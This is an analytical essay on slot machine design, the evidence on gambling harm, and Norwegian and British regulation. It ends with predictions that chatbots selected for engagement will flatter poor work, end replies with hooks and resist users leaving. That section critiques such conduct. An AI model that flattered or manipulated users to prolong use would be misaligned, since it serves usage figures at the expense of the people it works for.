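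That choice brings frequent small payouts, and it also makes a player's money last more predictably. Suppose two people each bring $100 and make 300 spins at $1. With a house edge of 10%, each loses $30 on average. The first bets the whole dollar on one line of a game as volatile as Double Diamond Deluxe, where the standard deviation of a spin was 6.35 times the stake. Over 300 spins, the standard deviation is 6.35 × √300, or about $110, so this player could easily run out of money early or finish well ahead. The second bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines. If the lines paid out independently, the standard deviation would shrink by a factor of √20 to about $25, and this player would almost certainly still have money after 300 spins. Real lines share symbols, so the reduction is smaller, but the second player is still more likely to be able to continue.

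Bonus rounds and stop buttons gave players a feeling of control. In one kind of bonus round, a joystick seemed to steer a bowling ball whose path the software had already determined. A stop button lets the player halt the reels early, but the result is already set when the reels begin to turn. Harrigan (2010), in a presentation to a New Hampshire gambling commission, listed the stop button among features that encourage false beliefs about the game. The button can also speed up play. If the reels normally turn for five seconds, a player who stops them after two can play up to two and a half times as many spins in the same period.

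Loyalty cards gave people a reason to come back. Nearly 82% of local gamblers in Las Vegas belonged to a loyalty club, which rewarded them with free meals and rooms according to how much they played. The cards also let the casino record which games they chose, how fast they played, how long they stayed, what they lost and how often they visited. Casinos also employ hosts to look after valuable customers personally and invite them back, and card records make it easier to identify those customers among slot players.

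Machines of this period could use little of that information to change the game. A machine could match a player's speed, but a Nevada casino that wanted a different payout rate had to buy and install a new chip. One entrepreneur told Schüll about plans to patent a system that would lower the payout rate when the displayed jackpot grew large enough to attract people anyway. That system would still have treated all players alike.

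### Losses disguised as wins

When a player bets on many lines, a winning spin can pay less than the total bet, which rarely happens on single-line machines. Suppose a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 8 credits while the others pay nothing. The machine highlights the winning symbols, plays its winning sounds and counts up the 8 credits, although the player is down 12. Randy Adams of the manufacturer Anchor Gaming described the effect to Schüll as the perception that "you're winning all the time, when you're really not".

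*Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) used design documents to work through all 259,440,000 possible results of the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania.

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses | Share of celebrated spins that lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 34% |
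| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% | 51% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% | 56% |

Real wins also become more common as the player adds lines, so some of the extra excitement is warranted. But going from 5 lines to 15 raises the rate of real wins by only 2.3 percentage points, while the rate of disguised losses rises by 12.4 points.

Harrigan and colleagues found a similar pattern by playing 10,000 spins on another game, Money Storm, half with one line and half with 20. The return to player was 90.5% both times. With 20 lines, the share of spins that paid something rose from 15.4% to 47.8%, but 62% of those payouts were smaller than the stake. At 2 cents a credit, the total loss was $9.50 with one line and about $190 with 20.

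To see how people react to disguised losses, Dixon and colleagues gave students $200 to put into a real Lobstermania slot machine. None of the students had played a casino slot machine in the past year. They bet $3.75 a spin on 15 lines for two 15-minute sessions. The researchers recorded how much the students' fingers sweated, a standard measure of arousal, and got usable data from 40 of them. Sweating increased by similar amounts after real wins and disguised losses, and by less after ordinary losses.

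The heartbeats of 39 students, however, slowed most after real wins, with no such extra slowing after disguised losses. This slowing marks the orienting response. Schüll (2013) later wrote that Harrigan and Dixon had found that gamblers' brains do not distinguish between the two. That goes further than this experiment, which measured sweat and heartbeats and found a difference in the heartbeats. The lack of a significant difference in a sample of 40 also does not prove that two reactions are equal.

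Jensen, Dixon and colleagues (2013), in *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, had 47 novices play 200 spins on a real machine and then estimate how often they had won. Those who had seen more disguised losses gave higher estimates. In a later session, the players described their play aloud, and most called disguised losses wins.

In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (2013), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues tested 96 slot machine players, including 19 with gambling problems. Each played 200 spins on a simulator with winning sounds and 200 without. Each set had 28 real wins and 28 losses disguised as wins. According to *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013), a press report on the study, players estimated an average of 33 wins without sound and 36 with it. Most players preferred the version with sound.

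These errors are real but fairly small. A player who counted every disguised loss as a win would have answered 56, but the average player added only five to eight wins. The wording of the question may have reduced the errors, because it asked how often people had won more than they wagered. The average could also reflect a few players who were completely fooled and many who were not.

The disguise seems to depend partly on sound. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played a negative sound after disguised losses. Players' pauses before the next spin were then closer in length to their pauses after ordinary losses.

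None of these findings shows that disguised losses keep people at a machine longer or cause gambling problems. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that the link to gambling problems rested on argument rather than data. The argument is reasonable, since people seem to like frequent payouts. In one experiment that Harrigan and colleagues cite, 83% of participants preferred a machine with frequent small payouts to one with larger, rarer ones. But as with near misses, a preference for a machine doesn't show that people stay at it longer.

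### What an hour of play costs

A player's average loss per hour depends on three quantities:

expected hourly loss = spins per hour × stake per spin × house edge

A player who spins every 2.5 seconds makes 1,440 spins an hour. At £2 a spin, that is £2,880 in stakes, of which a 5% house edge takes £144. Most of the stakes come from earlier payouts, so the player does not need to bring £2,880. On a machine with a handle, at 300 spins an hour, the same stake and edge would cost £30 an hour.

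The house edge alone is a poor guide to what a machine costs players, because a machine that keeps 5% of each bet costs more per hour than one that keeps 10% if people play it three times as fast for the same stake. The advertised value of a credit is an even worse guide. At 600 spins an hour, Money Storm costs about $1.14 an hour with one 2-cent credit on one line, $22.80 with one credit on each of 20 lines, and $114 at the maximum bet.

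Journalist Drew Rooke, quoted in *Facing up to Problem Gambling*, wrote that an Australian machine can take $600 to $1,200 an hour at its maximum bet and speed. Those are the expected losses from betting $5 and $10, respectively, every three seconds with a 10% house edge. Most people play more slowly and bet less.

### Where the revenue comes from

Estimates of how much of this money comes from people with gambling problems vary widely. Schüll puts the share at 30% to 60% of slot machine revenue, based on government-commissioned studies in the United States, Canada and Australia. Harrigan put the figure for slot machines in Ontario at 60%. But *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine Play* cites an estimate of 24.1% for all government-sponsored gambling in the same province.

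The two Ontario figures do not necessarily conflict. The lower one includes lotteries, which many people play cheaply and without trouble, and the same study reported a higher share for machines. Estimates also depend on how a study defines a gambling problem. Including people at moderate risk enlarges the group and raises its share of the money.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from asking people what they spend. If 10 people with gambling problems lose $900 each and 90 other gamblers lose $100 each, each group provides half the revenue. But if the first group reports only half of its losses and everyone else is accurate, a survey will put the first group's share at a third. Surveys may also miss the heaviest gamblers. Account records don't depend on memory, but one company's records do not show what its customers spend elsewhere or whether they have gambling problems.

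*Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, found six studies of how concentrated gambling spending is. In all six, people with gambling problems or at moderate risk of them accounted for a disproportionate share. One of the six, a Finnish study by Grönroos, Kouvonen and colleagues (2021), *Socio-Demographic Factors, Gambling Behaviour, and the Level of Gambling Expenditure*, found that the 2.8% of gamblers with gambling problems accounted for 18.8% of spending, about eight times as much per person as other gamblers.

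Spending was even more concentrated when the researchers ranked people only by how much they spent. The top 4.2% of spenders provided half the money, but only 29% of them had gambling problems by the study's measure. Some of the others could presumably afford it, and some may have had problems that the questions missed. A business can therefore depend heavily on a small number of customers, most of whom are not addicted, though in Finland almost half of the people with gambling problems were in that top group.

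### The machine or the player

The American Gaming Association, which represents the industry, argued in a 2010 paper on slot machines that the problem was "not in the products" but "within the individuals". The best evidence for this view is that most people who gamble do not become addicted. About 1–2% of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any time, and another 3–4% have less severe problems.

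Schüll objects that the general population includes many people who never gamble. Some estimates put the share of regular gamblers with problems at 20%. She argues that addiction develops through repeated interaction between a person and a machine, not from the machine alone, but that designers bear a particular responsibility because they set the terms of that interaction. In 2010, an independent federal commission in Australia similarly concluded that the games, their accessibility and the way venues operated mattered as much as the players' traits.

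Some of the evidence for Schüll's view is weaker than it looks. By the mid-1990s, most people at Gamblers Anonymous meetings in Las Vegas played only machines, whereas earlier members typically bet on cards or sports. In 2000, more than 90% of patients at one local clinic were there for video gambling. But 78% of residents already preferred machines by 1994, so machine players would have made up most of both groups even if all forms of gambling were equally risky. Schüll also found most of her interviewees through treatment and self-help groups, so their accounts are useful for describing addiction but not for estimating how often machines lead to it.

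Robert Breen, a psychiatrist, found that people who regularly played video machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other forms of gambling. This was true even of people who had regularly gambled in other ways without problems, so any vulnerability they had was not enough to cause addiction before. But some may have turned to machines because their lives had got worse. Machines were also in supermarkets and petrol stations, so easy access, rather than design, may explain part of the difference.

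The two views conflict less than the slogans suggest, because personal vulnerability could largely determine which players get into trouble while design affects how many do. The clearest test would be to randomly vary one feature, such as speed or the sounds after disguised losses, across machines in real venues and follow regular players risking their own money. If design matters, fewer people should develop problems on the altered machines, whereas if the industry is right, roughly the same people should develop them either way, perhaps by playing the altered machines for longer or moving to another game.

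Without such an experiment, researchers have to compare places. *A meta-regression analysis of 41 Australian problem gambling prevalence estimates* (Markham, Young and colleagues, 2017) examined whether gambling problems are more common where people lose more money on machines. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because people with gambling problems lose so much that having more of them would itself raise a place's losses. A better study would measure people's vulnerability in two similar towns before machines arrived in one of them, then follow both groups.

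## Gambling machine rules and their results, 2001 to 2026

Several governments have changed gambling machines for a whole population at once. These changes are better evidence of the effect of design than a comparison of two towns, although none was a proper experiment. The largest was in 2007, when Norway removed every slot machine from its shops and stations.

### Norway's slot machine ban

In 2001 more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. Treatment services reported that more people were seeking help with gambling, and the government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on machines. The private companies sued, and the case went through all three levels of the courts. Before the final verdict, the government banned banknote acceptors from July 1, 2006, so players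 had to use coins. The government then won the case, and the machines disappeared at the end of June 2007.

Norsk Tipping introduced replacement terminals, called Multix, mainly from 2009, and installed about one for every five old machines. Players needed a personal card, which let a central server add up their losses and stop them at an upper limit. They could also choose a lower limit for themselves or exclude themselves. The terminals had less intense sound and pictures than the old machines, according to McAuliffe and colleagues, and did not accept banknotes.

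*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined 14 years of telephone surveys in which 28,251 people aged 15 or over said which games they had played in the previous 12 months. The table gives averages from a statistical model of their answers.

| Share who had gambled in the past year | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or Multix terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
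| Games in bingo premises | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any game | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Machine play fell by 17.2 percentage points after the ban. Gambling on foreign websites rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant in the simplest version of the model. Bingo premises, which still had games similar to the old slot machines, also gained 0.6 points, mostly from women. Even if every additional player in the three smaller categories had come from slot machines, and none was counted twice, they would make up only about an eighth of the people who stopped playing machines.

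These percentages give equal weight to people who played once a year and people who played every day, so they could miss a few heavy players moving a lot of money to other gambling. Revenue figures provide a rough check. Norwegians lost 11.7 billion kroner on gambling in 2005, of which slot machines took 45%, or about 5.3 billion. By 2008, with the old machines gone and few new ones in place, total losses had fallen to 7.9 billion, so losses on other gambling must have risen by about 1.5 billion, or 28% of what the machines had taken. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, and the totals may not include everything lost on foreign websites. Displacement still looks larger when measured in money than in people, though much smaller than the fall in total losses.

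Harm seems to have fallen too. Calls to the national gambling helpline dropped from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. On a standard questionnaire, the share of people with gambling problems or at moderate risk of them fell from 5.5% to 3.6% over the same period, though the surveys did not all use the same methods. A panel study avoids some of this difficulty because it is based on interviews with the same 1,293 slot machine players before and after the ban. They gambled less overall afterwards and had fewer gambling problems.

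The earlier ban on banknotes may have helped by itself. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes school surveys of about 60,000 Norwegian teenagers. After that ban, teenagers played slot machines 20% less often, and the proportion with gambling problems fell by 20%. Public concern about gambling was also growing at the time, so some teenagers may have lost interest for reasons other than the ban.

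Only 10% of the people the survey company tried to reach by telephone took part in June 2010, and 4% in an identical survey in June 2020. The share of interviews on mobile phones also rose from 29% to 94% over the 14 years. These weaknesses are very unlikely to have produced the collapse in machine play, since the machines were gone, but they could easily hide or create a change as small as the one for foreign websites. At least one of the researchers also worked for the Norwegian gambling regulator, which had commissioned the surveys.

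Without a comparison country, it is also hard to know how much of the fall in overall gambling came from the ban. Participation fell in Sweden and Denmark over roughly the same period but rose in Finland and Iceland. Sweden's decline was gradual, while Norway's was steepest from 2005 to 2007, which suggests the machine restrictions had some effect on overall gambling.

The later figures are less encouraging. In 2014 Norsk Tipping began offering online casino games to attract people who were using foreign sites. Players had to set a personal loss limit, and the company also capped their losses. Participation in such games rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, while the share of people using foreign sites barely changed. Engebø and colleagues think the regulated games may have stopped the foreign sites from growing. This is plausible because foreign companies were spending much more on television advertising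 in Norway, but the government was also restricting their advertising and payments, which could have had the same effect.

By 2019, 58% of Norwegian gamblers had gambled online in the past year, up from 26% in 2013. The share of people with gambling problems or at moderate risk was back up to 4.5%. The ban had removed machines from bus stations, but many people there now had casino games on their phones.

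### Machine numbers, bet size and speed

In the mid-2000s, South Australia removed only some of its machines, and revenue did not fall, perhaps because many machines had been standing idle. A pub with 40 machines and never more than 25 players at once could lose six machines without turning anyone away. In Norway, by contrast, players had no similar machine in the next shop, and the terminals that eventually arrived limited their losses.

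Changing how each machine works might therefore do more than removing some of them. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviews an Australian study by Sharpe and colleagues, who modified eight machines in real venues and watched 779 gamblers use them. People who played machines with a maximum bet of $1 played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less money. They also drank and smoked less while playing. Neither slowing the game from 3.5 to 5 seconds a spin nor refusing banknotes larger than $20 made a significant difference.

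The result for speed seems odd at first, because a player who always spins as fast as possible would make 30% fewer bets an hour on the slower machine. Many players may already wait longer between spins than the slower machine requires. The players who do spin at full speed may also be the ones with gambling problems, and the study included too few of them to tell. Linnet and colleagues compared two-second and three-second spins in a Danish laboratory. Of the 15 people with a gambling disorder, nine (60%) played the faster game until someone told them to stop, compared with six (40%) on the slower game, a difference of only three people.

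In a later and much larger experiment, Newall and colleagues assigned 1,002 experienced online gamblers to a roulette game at normal or reduced speed. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reports that people in the slower group bet less money but spent more time gambling. A regulator would therefore have judged the change a success by money bet but a failure by time on device. Money seems the better measure for gambling, though the extra time may also harm someone who gambles to escape the rest of life.

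The evidence for a lower maximum bet is promising, but it comes largely from one field study in which people knew researchers were watching. The study measured play on the machines and could not show whether people gambled more elsewhere to compensate or developed fewer problems over the following years.

### Messages, breaks and optional limits

Pop-up messages are cheaper and less controversial than changes to the game. Auer and colleagues tested one on a real gambling website. After 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play, the message showed players how many games they had played and let them choose whether to continue. Before the website added the message, 5 of the 4,220 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there. Afterwards, 45 of 4,205 did, a ninefold increase, but players still continued in about 99% of the sessions where the message appeared.

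A longer version told players that few people played so many games and that their chances did not improve with time. It stopped 1.4% of sessions, against 0.7% for the simple message in the same study, so the wording seems to matter a little. The analysis counted only people who stopped immediately, so it would have missed anyone who stopped ten minutes later because of the message.

Other experiments with pop-ups have had mixed results. Riley and colleagues reviewed nine studies of general messages, several of which found no useful effect. In one of them, Harris and Parke found that a message slowed people's betting when they were losing, but that the average stake went up after the message whether they were winning or losing. Rockloff and colleagues had more success when they combined a message with a change to the game. After a set period, they told players that they could no longer win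 the jackpot, and those players slowed down. This probably worked better than asking people to reflect because it removed one of their reasons for continuing.

Forced breaks interrupt play regardless of what the player thinks of a message, but short ones have not worked well. Norwegian terminals stopped for 90 seconds after an hour of play, and data on 7,190 players showed no reduction in gambling afterwards. In a laboratory study, students reported stronger cravings after a three-minute break than after no break, and the strongest cravings after an eight-minute break.

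A European gambling company imposed a full hour's break on customers who had deposited money at least ten times in 24 hours. Among 2,021 British customers, the share who stopped gambling for the rest of the day rose from 0.1% to 45%, and the share who stopped depositing rose from 27% to 68%. An hour may be long enough for a craving to pass or for somebody to come home, but it may also be long enough to open an account with another company, which would not appear in the first company's records.

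Hardly anyone chooses to set a spending limit. In an analysis of almost 50,000 online gamblers, only 1.31% did. Of those who did, the heaviest gamblers cut their spending more than similar people without limits, but people who set a limit have usually already decided to cut down. They may also have just had an unusually bad month, after which their losses would probably have fallen anyway.

Encouraging people to set limits has not solved this. Heirene and Gainsbury sent messages to customers of Australian betting websites, and 0.71% of those who received one set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08% of those who received none. Ivanova and colleagues also used prompts to get more people to set limits, but this did not reduce gambling. According to Riley and colleagues, few people use these tools partly because they think the tools are for gamblers who already have a problem.

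The Canadian province of Nova Scotia and the Australian state of Victoria both let players in venues set limits but did not require them to. Compulsory limits, like those on Norway's terminals and Norsk Tipping's website, also cover people who would never ask for one. Norway introduced its limit together with fewer machines, compulsory cards and less intense games, so it is unclear how much a compulsory limit helps on its own.

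### Calling the heaviest losers

Norsk Tipping also tried telephoning its customers. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial among the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most money in the previous year. The researchers formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex with similar ages and losses. In each group, they randomly chose one person to receive a call, one a letter and one nothing.

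The callers told customers that they were among the biggest losers and asked if they had time to talk. They then asked customers to guess their losses for the year and offered them the true figure. The callers were trained in motivational interviewing, a technique that encourages people to state their own reasons for changing, and could help a customer set a limit during the call. The average call lasted six minutes.

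The main measure was theoretical loss, the amount staked multiplied by the house edge, which shows how much someone gambled regardless of luck. Over the next 12 months, theoretical loss fell by 30% in the telephone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the control group. The 7% fall shows why a trial needs a control group, since people chosen for an exceptionally bad year tend to have a better one next, even if nobody contacts them.

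The calls therefore seem to have reduced gambling by about 23 percentage points more than doing nothing. That may be too high for a whole programme, because staff reached only 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to call. The accompanying graph covers only the 596 groups in which both the call and the letter got through. If the 30% also refers to those groups, and the people staff could not reach behaved like the control group, the average reduction across everyone on the list would be nearer 22%, which is still large for a six-minute conversation.

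The company's own data cannot show whether some customers moved their gambling to foreign sites, or whether lower losses meant fewer debts or less distress. But the trial randomly assigned real customers gambling real money and followed them for a year, a rare combination in this field.

It is also unclear whether a private company would make the calls as well as Norsk Tipping, which the state owns. A private operator that telephones its most profitable customers and persuades them to spend 30% less has to explain this to its shareholders. Automated messages are a tempting alternative. Britain's national regulator, the Gambling Commission, reports in its *Market overview* (2026) that operators' contacts with customers over signs of risk rose 32% year on year to 5.2 million in January to March 2026. Most of these contacts were automated, and the number staff made directly fell by 9%.

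### Britain's rules for betting shops and online slots

In 2019 the British government cut the maximum stake for roulette-style games on touch-screen terminals in betting shops from £100 to £2. This was a much larger cut than any in the experiments, but the regulator's current data series on betting shops begins in March 2020, too late to show the cut's effect. According to that series, machines in the largest chains still took £276 million in the first three months of 2026. The average session cost the player £12.48, more than three times the average for an online slots session.

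Online slots had no legal maximum stake in 2021, and the Gambling Commission (2021) began by regulating the design of the games. It noted that slots players spent an average of £67 a month, compared with £36 for other casino products. From October 31, 2021, a spin had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The rules banned auto-play and features that sped up the game or gave players an illusion of control. They also banned winning sounds and images when the payout was no larger than the stake, which covers losses disguised as wins. Operators had to show players how long they had played and how much they had won or lost.

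Nevada's rules on near misses had addressed whether a display was honest. Britain went further and banned features because they made play more intense, even though the research on some of them was thin. For instance, nobody had shown that losses disguised as wins keep people at a machine. Banning them still seems reasonable, because removing the celebratory effects from a loss has no obvious downside for players.

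The regulator assessed the results in 2023. According to the law firm news service CMS Law-Now, the share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9% after the change, and the average number of sessions a month rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million. If the two sets of figures cover the same periods, the number of sessions longer than an hour rose from about 2.5 million a month to 2.7 million, even though they made up a smaller share of the total.

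In the six months after the change, the number of spins above £2 fell by more than 165 million and stakes above £100 fell by over half, even though people made more spins in total. Players evidently did not make up for slower games by betting more on each one. But the company Flutter had capped stakes at £10 across all its brands in 2021, which could explain much of the fall in the largest stakes.

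The survey results were less impressive. The share of players who reported a binge on slots was stable, and the share who spent more than they could afford fell only slightly. Players' awareness of how much time and money they had spent hardly changed, even though the rules put both figures on the screen. The regulator also found no significant loss of enjoyment. *A prime slot*, a summary by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, reports the regulator's warning that it would become harder over time to attribute any change to these rules.

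### The 2025 limits on stakes

The next step was a maximum stake online. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked for views on limits between £2 and £15 a spin. DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024) reports that 44% of respondents chose £2, while nearly all the gambling companies argued for £10. The companies said a lower limit would drive customers to illegal sites, and some cited Germany's €1 limit as a warning.

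The government settled on a limit of £5 for people aged 25 or over, which matched the limit for slot machines in casinos, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24. It reasoned that young adults had higher rates of gambling problems and usually less money. The £5 limit began on April 9, 2025 and the £2 limit on May 21, according to *Gambling White Paper*, a timeline of the reforms by the law firm Wiggin.

The limits have the largest effect on the most extreme betting. At one spin every 2.5 seconds and a house edge of 5%, someone betting £100 a spin would lose £7,200 an hour on average. At £5 a spin, the expected loss is £360 an hour. That is still a lot of money, but slower losses leave more time for the player to notice them or for the company's monitoring system to detect them.

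Most players rarely bet more than £5 a spin. About 20% of customers did so at least once a year, but only 0.7% of those aged 25 or over did so on more than half of their spins. The government's document gives the share of all spins above £5 as 0.06% in one place and 0.6% in another. The larger figure fits its other numbers better. DCMS expected the limits to cut slots revenue by £166 million a year, or 5.2%. If 0.6% of roughly 76 billion spins were affected, that is a loss of 36 pence per affected spin. Operators keeping 5% of stakes would lose that much if the average stake on those spins fell by about £7. If only 0.06% were affected, the average stake would have to fall by about £73, but most bets above £5 were below £20.

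DCMS did not forecast how a stake limit would affect harm. It said too many other factors contribute to gambling problems to estimate the limit's effect by itself.

### Higher revenue from shorter sessions

The most recent figures compare January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the limits began. They cover the largest online operators. Revenue means the money players staked minus their winnings.

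| Online slots in Britain | January–March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Sessions | 202 million | +18% |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Revenue per session | £3.82 | −5% |
| Spins per session | 124 | −9% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |

Spins per session fell from 136 to 124, and players lost 5% less per session. The companies' revenue still rose 12% because the number of sessions rose 18% (1.18 × 0.95 ≈ 1.12).

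Some of the increase in sessions may come from how they were counted. The Gambling Commission warns that several operators changed how they measure session length during the year. Suppose someone makes 80 spins, stops for 20 minutes to eat and then makes 56 more. One company might record a single session of 136 spins, and another might record two sessions averaging 68. If a company switches from the first method to the second, it will record more sessions, and shorter ones, even if its customers play as before. The switch may also explain some of the apparent fall in sessions longer than an hour.

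Total revenue, spins and active accounts do not depend on where a session ends, so they are safer to compare. Revenue rose faster than the number of accounts, so the average active account lost about 6% more than a year earlier, before allowing for inflation. Revenue per spin also rose, from about 2.9 pence to 3.1 pence. A maximum stake would lower that figure if nothing else changed. Perhaps people who used to bet 20 pence were betting 30, or players had moved to games with a larger house edge. The published totals do not show which explanation is right.

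The average session lasted 15 minutes, which works out at about one spin every seven seconds. The 2.5-second minimum from 2021 therefore has little effect on the average player. It affects people who play unusually fast, much as the £5 limit affects people who bet unusually large amounts.

None of this shows that the limits failed. DCMS forecast that revenue would be 5.2% lower than it would have been without them, not 5.2% lower than the previous year. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 18%, growth of 12% would match the forecast. No one knows whether it would have grown that fast, because the limits applied to every licensed company at once, leaving none for comparison.

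The totals are also a poor measure of harm, since they do not show who lost the money. For example, one of 100 players might lose £2,000 a month and the others £40 each. If the limits cut the first player's losses to £1,000 and the others' losses rose to £57 each, revenue would rise by 11%. Most people would call that an improvement, at least if the other 99 could afford the extra £17. But revenue could rise by the same amount because heavy players lost more, over a larger number of shorter visits.

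Industry-wide figures are no more helpful on this. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino revenue, which includes slots, rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026, while online betting revenue fell 6.6%. Some gamblers may have switched from sports betting to casino games. The figures come from licensed companies, so they don't measure how many people went to illegal sites for higher stakes. Still, the growth suggests that the limits did not drive large numbers of customers away from licensed slots.

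An official evaluation by the National Centre for Social Research, an independent research institute, should eventually provide more evidence. It covers the stake limits and several other reforms, using interviews, diaries, surveys and data from some of the operators. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, wrote for the regulator in February that a report would appear by the end of the year but would not be a definitive verdict on the reforms. A minister repeated the timetable in May, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). The report had not appeared by early December. The regulator has stopped publishing the quarterly figures in this form, so outsiders will find it harder to follow what happens next.

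Researchers could use the different stake limits for younger and older adults to study the limits' effects. People aged 24 can stake up to £2 a spin and people aged 25 can stake up to £5, but the two groups are otherwise much alike. Companies know their customers' ages, so researchers could check whether losses jump at the 25th birthday, and whether the jump is larger than it was before 2025. But only 2.1% of young adults staked more than £2 on most of their spins before the limits, so researchers would need records from many accounts to find an effect. They would also have to ask the affected people whether their lives had improved.

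## Predictions for generative systems

Norway and Britain changed their gambling machines after decades of selection had already shaped them. Generative AI is much younger, but the history of gambling and television suggests, even without evidence from chatbots, what it should become if developers select it for how much people use it. Some features of the older products may work only in gambling or television, so a feature should carry over only if the reason it succeeded applies to any product selected this way. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues supplies some of these reasons.

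### Two ways to lengthen a session

As before, *q* (the span) is the chance that the considered self still wants more after an item, and *p* (the "moreishness") is the chance that the item hooks the impulsive self. The average value of a wanted item is *v*, and the value of doing something else is *W*. An item could be a video or a chatbot's reply.

expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

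expected benefit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

Changes to a product rarely raise *p* alone, and a livelier reply may be both more enjoyable and harder to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also consider content whose value rises with its moreishness. Suppose, for example, that *q* is 0.5, *W* is 1 and *v* is 2 + 2*p*.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Value of an item (*v*) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
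|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.84 | 3.68 | 7.25 | 0.1 |

A developer moving down this table would see longer sessions at every step. The first step helps users, and a survey might well confirm that. The next steps remove nearly all of the benefit, and slightly above 0.84 the user stops using the product. A company could therefore have real evidence that use and benefit rise together, and harm users by continuing to act on it.

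Even without impulse, use can rise while benefit falls if users take longer to get what they came for. Suppose *p* is 0 and *W* is 1. A chatbot that answers directly, with *v* at 4 and *q* at 0.5, gives two replies on average and a benefit of 6. One that spreads its help over more replies, with *v* at 1.5 and *q* at 0.8, gives five replies on average and a benefit of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises use is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish than that content or has a longer span and a lower value.

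The model leaves out habit and assumes that users correctly foresee how much they will benefit from a session. It is most useful for predicting what happens within a session. The predictions about regular and absent users are based more on what casinos did.

### Stopping and leaving

If chatbots are selected for how much people use them, they should end up with no natural stopping point. CBS deliberately removed one from television in early 1993, when it moved the commercials that ran between two comedies into the programmes themselves. Carter's *Networks Are Considering Not Giving Viewers a 'Break'* (1993) reports that the second comedy, *Love and War*, had been keeping about 75% of the first one's viewers and kept almost 85% after the change. This is weak evidence, since the comedy may simply have become more popular. When *Seinfeld* improved after a similar change at NBC, the network's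 own scheduler preferred to credit the show. Slot machine makers also tried to remove stopping points. Schüll describes machines with built-in television screens and bingo ticket printers, which gave players fewer reasons to get up.

In the model, a pause gives the considered self a chance to leave. Autoplay removes the pause by starting the next video without a click. A chatbot could do something similar by ending every reply with a question or an offer to do more.

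Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using breaks as a test. If many people leave straight after a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. If few leave, it is risky to conclude that impulse was not keeping them there, because a weak break may not interrupt it at all. Pop-up messages ended very few long slots sessions, but almost half of one company's heavy depositors stopped for the day after a compulsory hour's break.

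The next prediction is that the product will try to hold people as they are about to leave, because a small change there can add a lot of use. Television used cliffhangers and "living credits", comic scenes shown beside the closing names, which the Los Angeles Times' *The End Game* described in 1993. Casinos looked for what Schüll calls "pain points", the events in a game that typically make a particular player quit. In *Inside the casino, the house is always watching*, she told Selinger about a casino company that sent a "luck ambassador" with a bonus to players who seemed about to leave. Players disliked the interruption, so inventors were working on machines that would set aside a small part of the stakes and pay it back as a bonus when the software detected that a player was about to quit.

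The failure of the luck ambassadors suggests that the hook is likely to appear inside the conversation, perhaps as an unfinished story or a question about something the user said earlier. A separate pop-up would interrupt the absorption it is meant to prolong.

*Coping with grazing*, a study of the 1992–93 and 1993–94 television seasons, found that the third-placed network and the networks with the youngest target audiences used fast transitions between programmes the most. If that pattern carries over, hooks should appear first, and be most common, in products that are behind their rivals or aimed at the young.

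### Praise, retries and speed

Selecting AI systems for how much people use them should also produce praise for poor work, much as slot machines celebrate losses disguised as wins. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* (Graydon, Stange and Dixon, 2018) reports an experiment in which 33 students divided 100 spins as they liked among four games. Two games paid back 115% of stakes and two paid back 85%, and one game in each pair included disguised losses. The students then chose one game to keep playing.

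| Game | With disguised losses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pays back 115% | 58% | 24% |
| Pays back 85% | 15% | 3% |

More students chose the games with losses disguised as wins, even though the other games offered the same return through larger wins. But 82% chose a game that paid them more than they staked, so the real return seems to have mattered more than the disguise. By analogy, false praise should make a useful chatbot more popular but not make up for a chatbot being useless.

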